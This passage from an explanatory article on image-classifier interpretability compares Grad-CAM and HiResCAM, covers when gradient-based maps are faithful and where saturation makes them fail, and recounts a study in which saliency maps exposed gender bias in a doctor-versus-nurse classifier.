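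Nothing obvious in training would make a network move features around like this, and the pointing-game results suggest that cells mostly respond to what is near them. On the difficult photographs, Grad-CAM's brightest point in a ResNet-50 was on or close to the right object 82.3% of the time. This supports using the map to say "the dog rather than the cat", but not to make a claim about the dog's left ear. Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't support such a claim either, because it is about cells.

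### When the gradient's position is worth keeping

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are equivalent when applied to the last feature maps of a ResNet or any other network with global average pooling and one linear layer. For a network that flattens its feature maps into one fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives each location's actual contribution to the class score, while Grad-CAM may get the sign wrong. Draelos and Carin recommend using only these two kinds of network when an explanation has to be trustworthy.

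Even with several fully connected layers, keeping the gradient's position is still better for ruling out locations, because a cell with no route to the output has a gradient of exactly zero. But under saturation, a cell can also have a zero gradient when the prediction depends on it, so HiResCAM has the same weakness that gradient × input has at the pixels.

A coarse map can be enough to suggest that a network has learned a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network was using faces and hairstyles. After they retrained it with more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, and in their examples the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The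 accuracy gain was a check that didn't depend on the maps.
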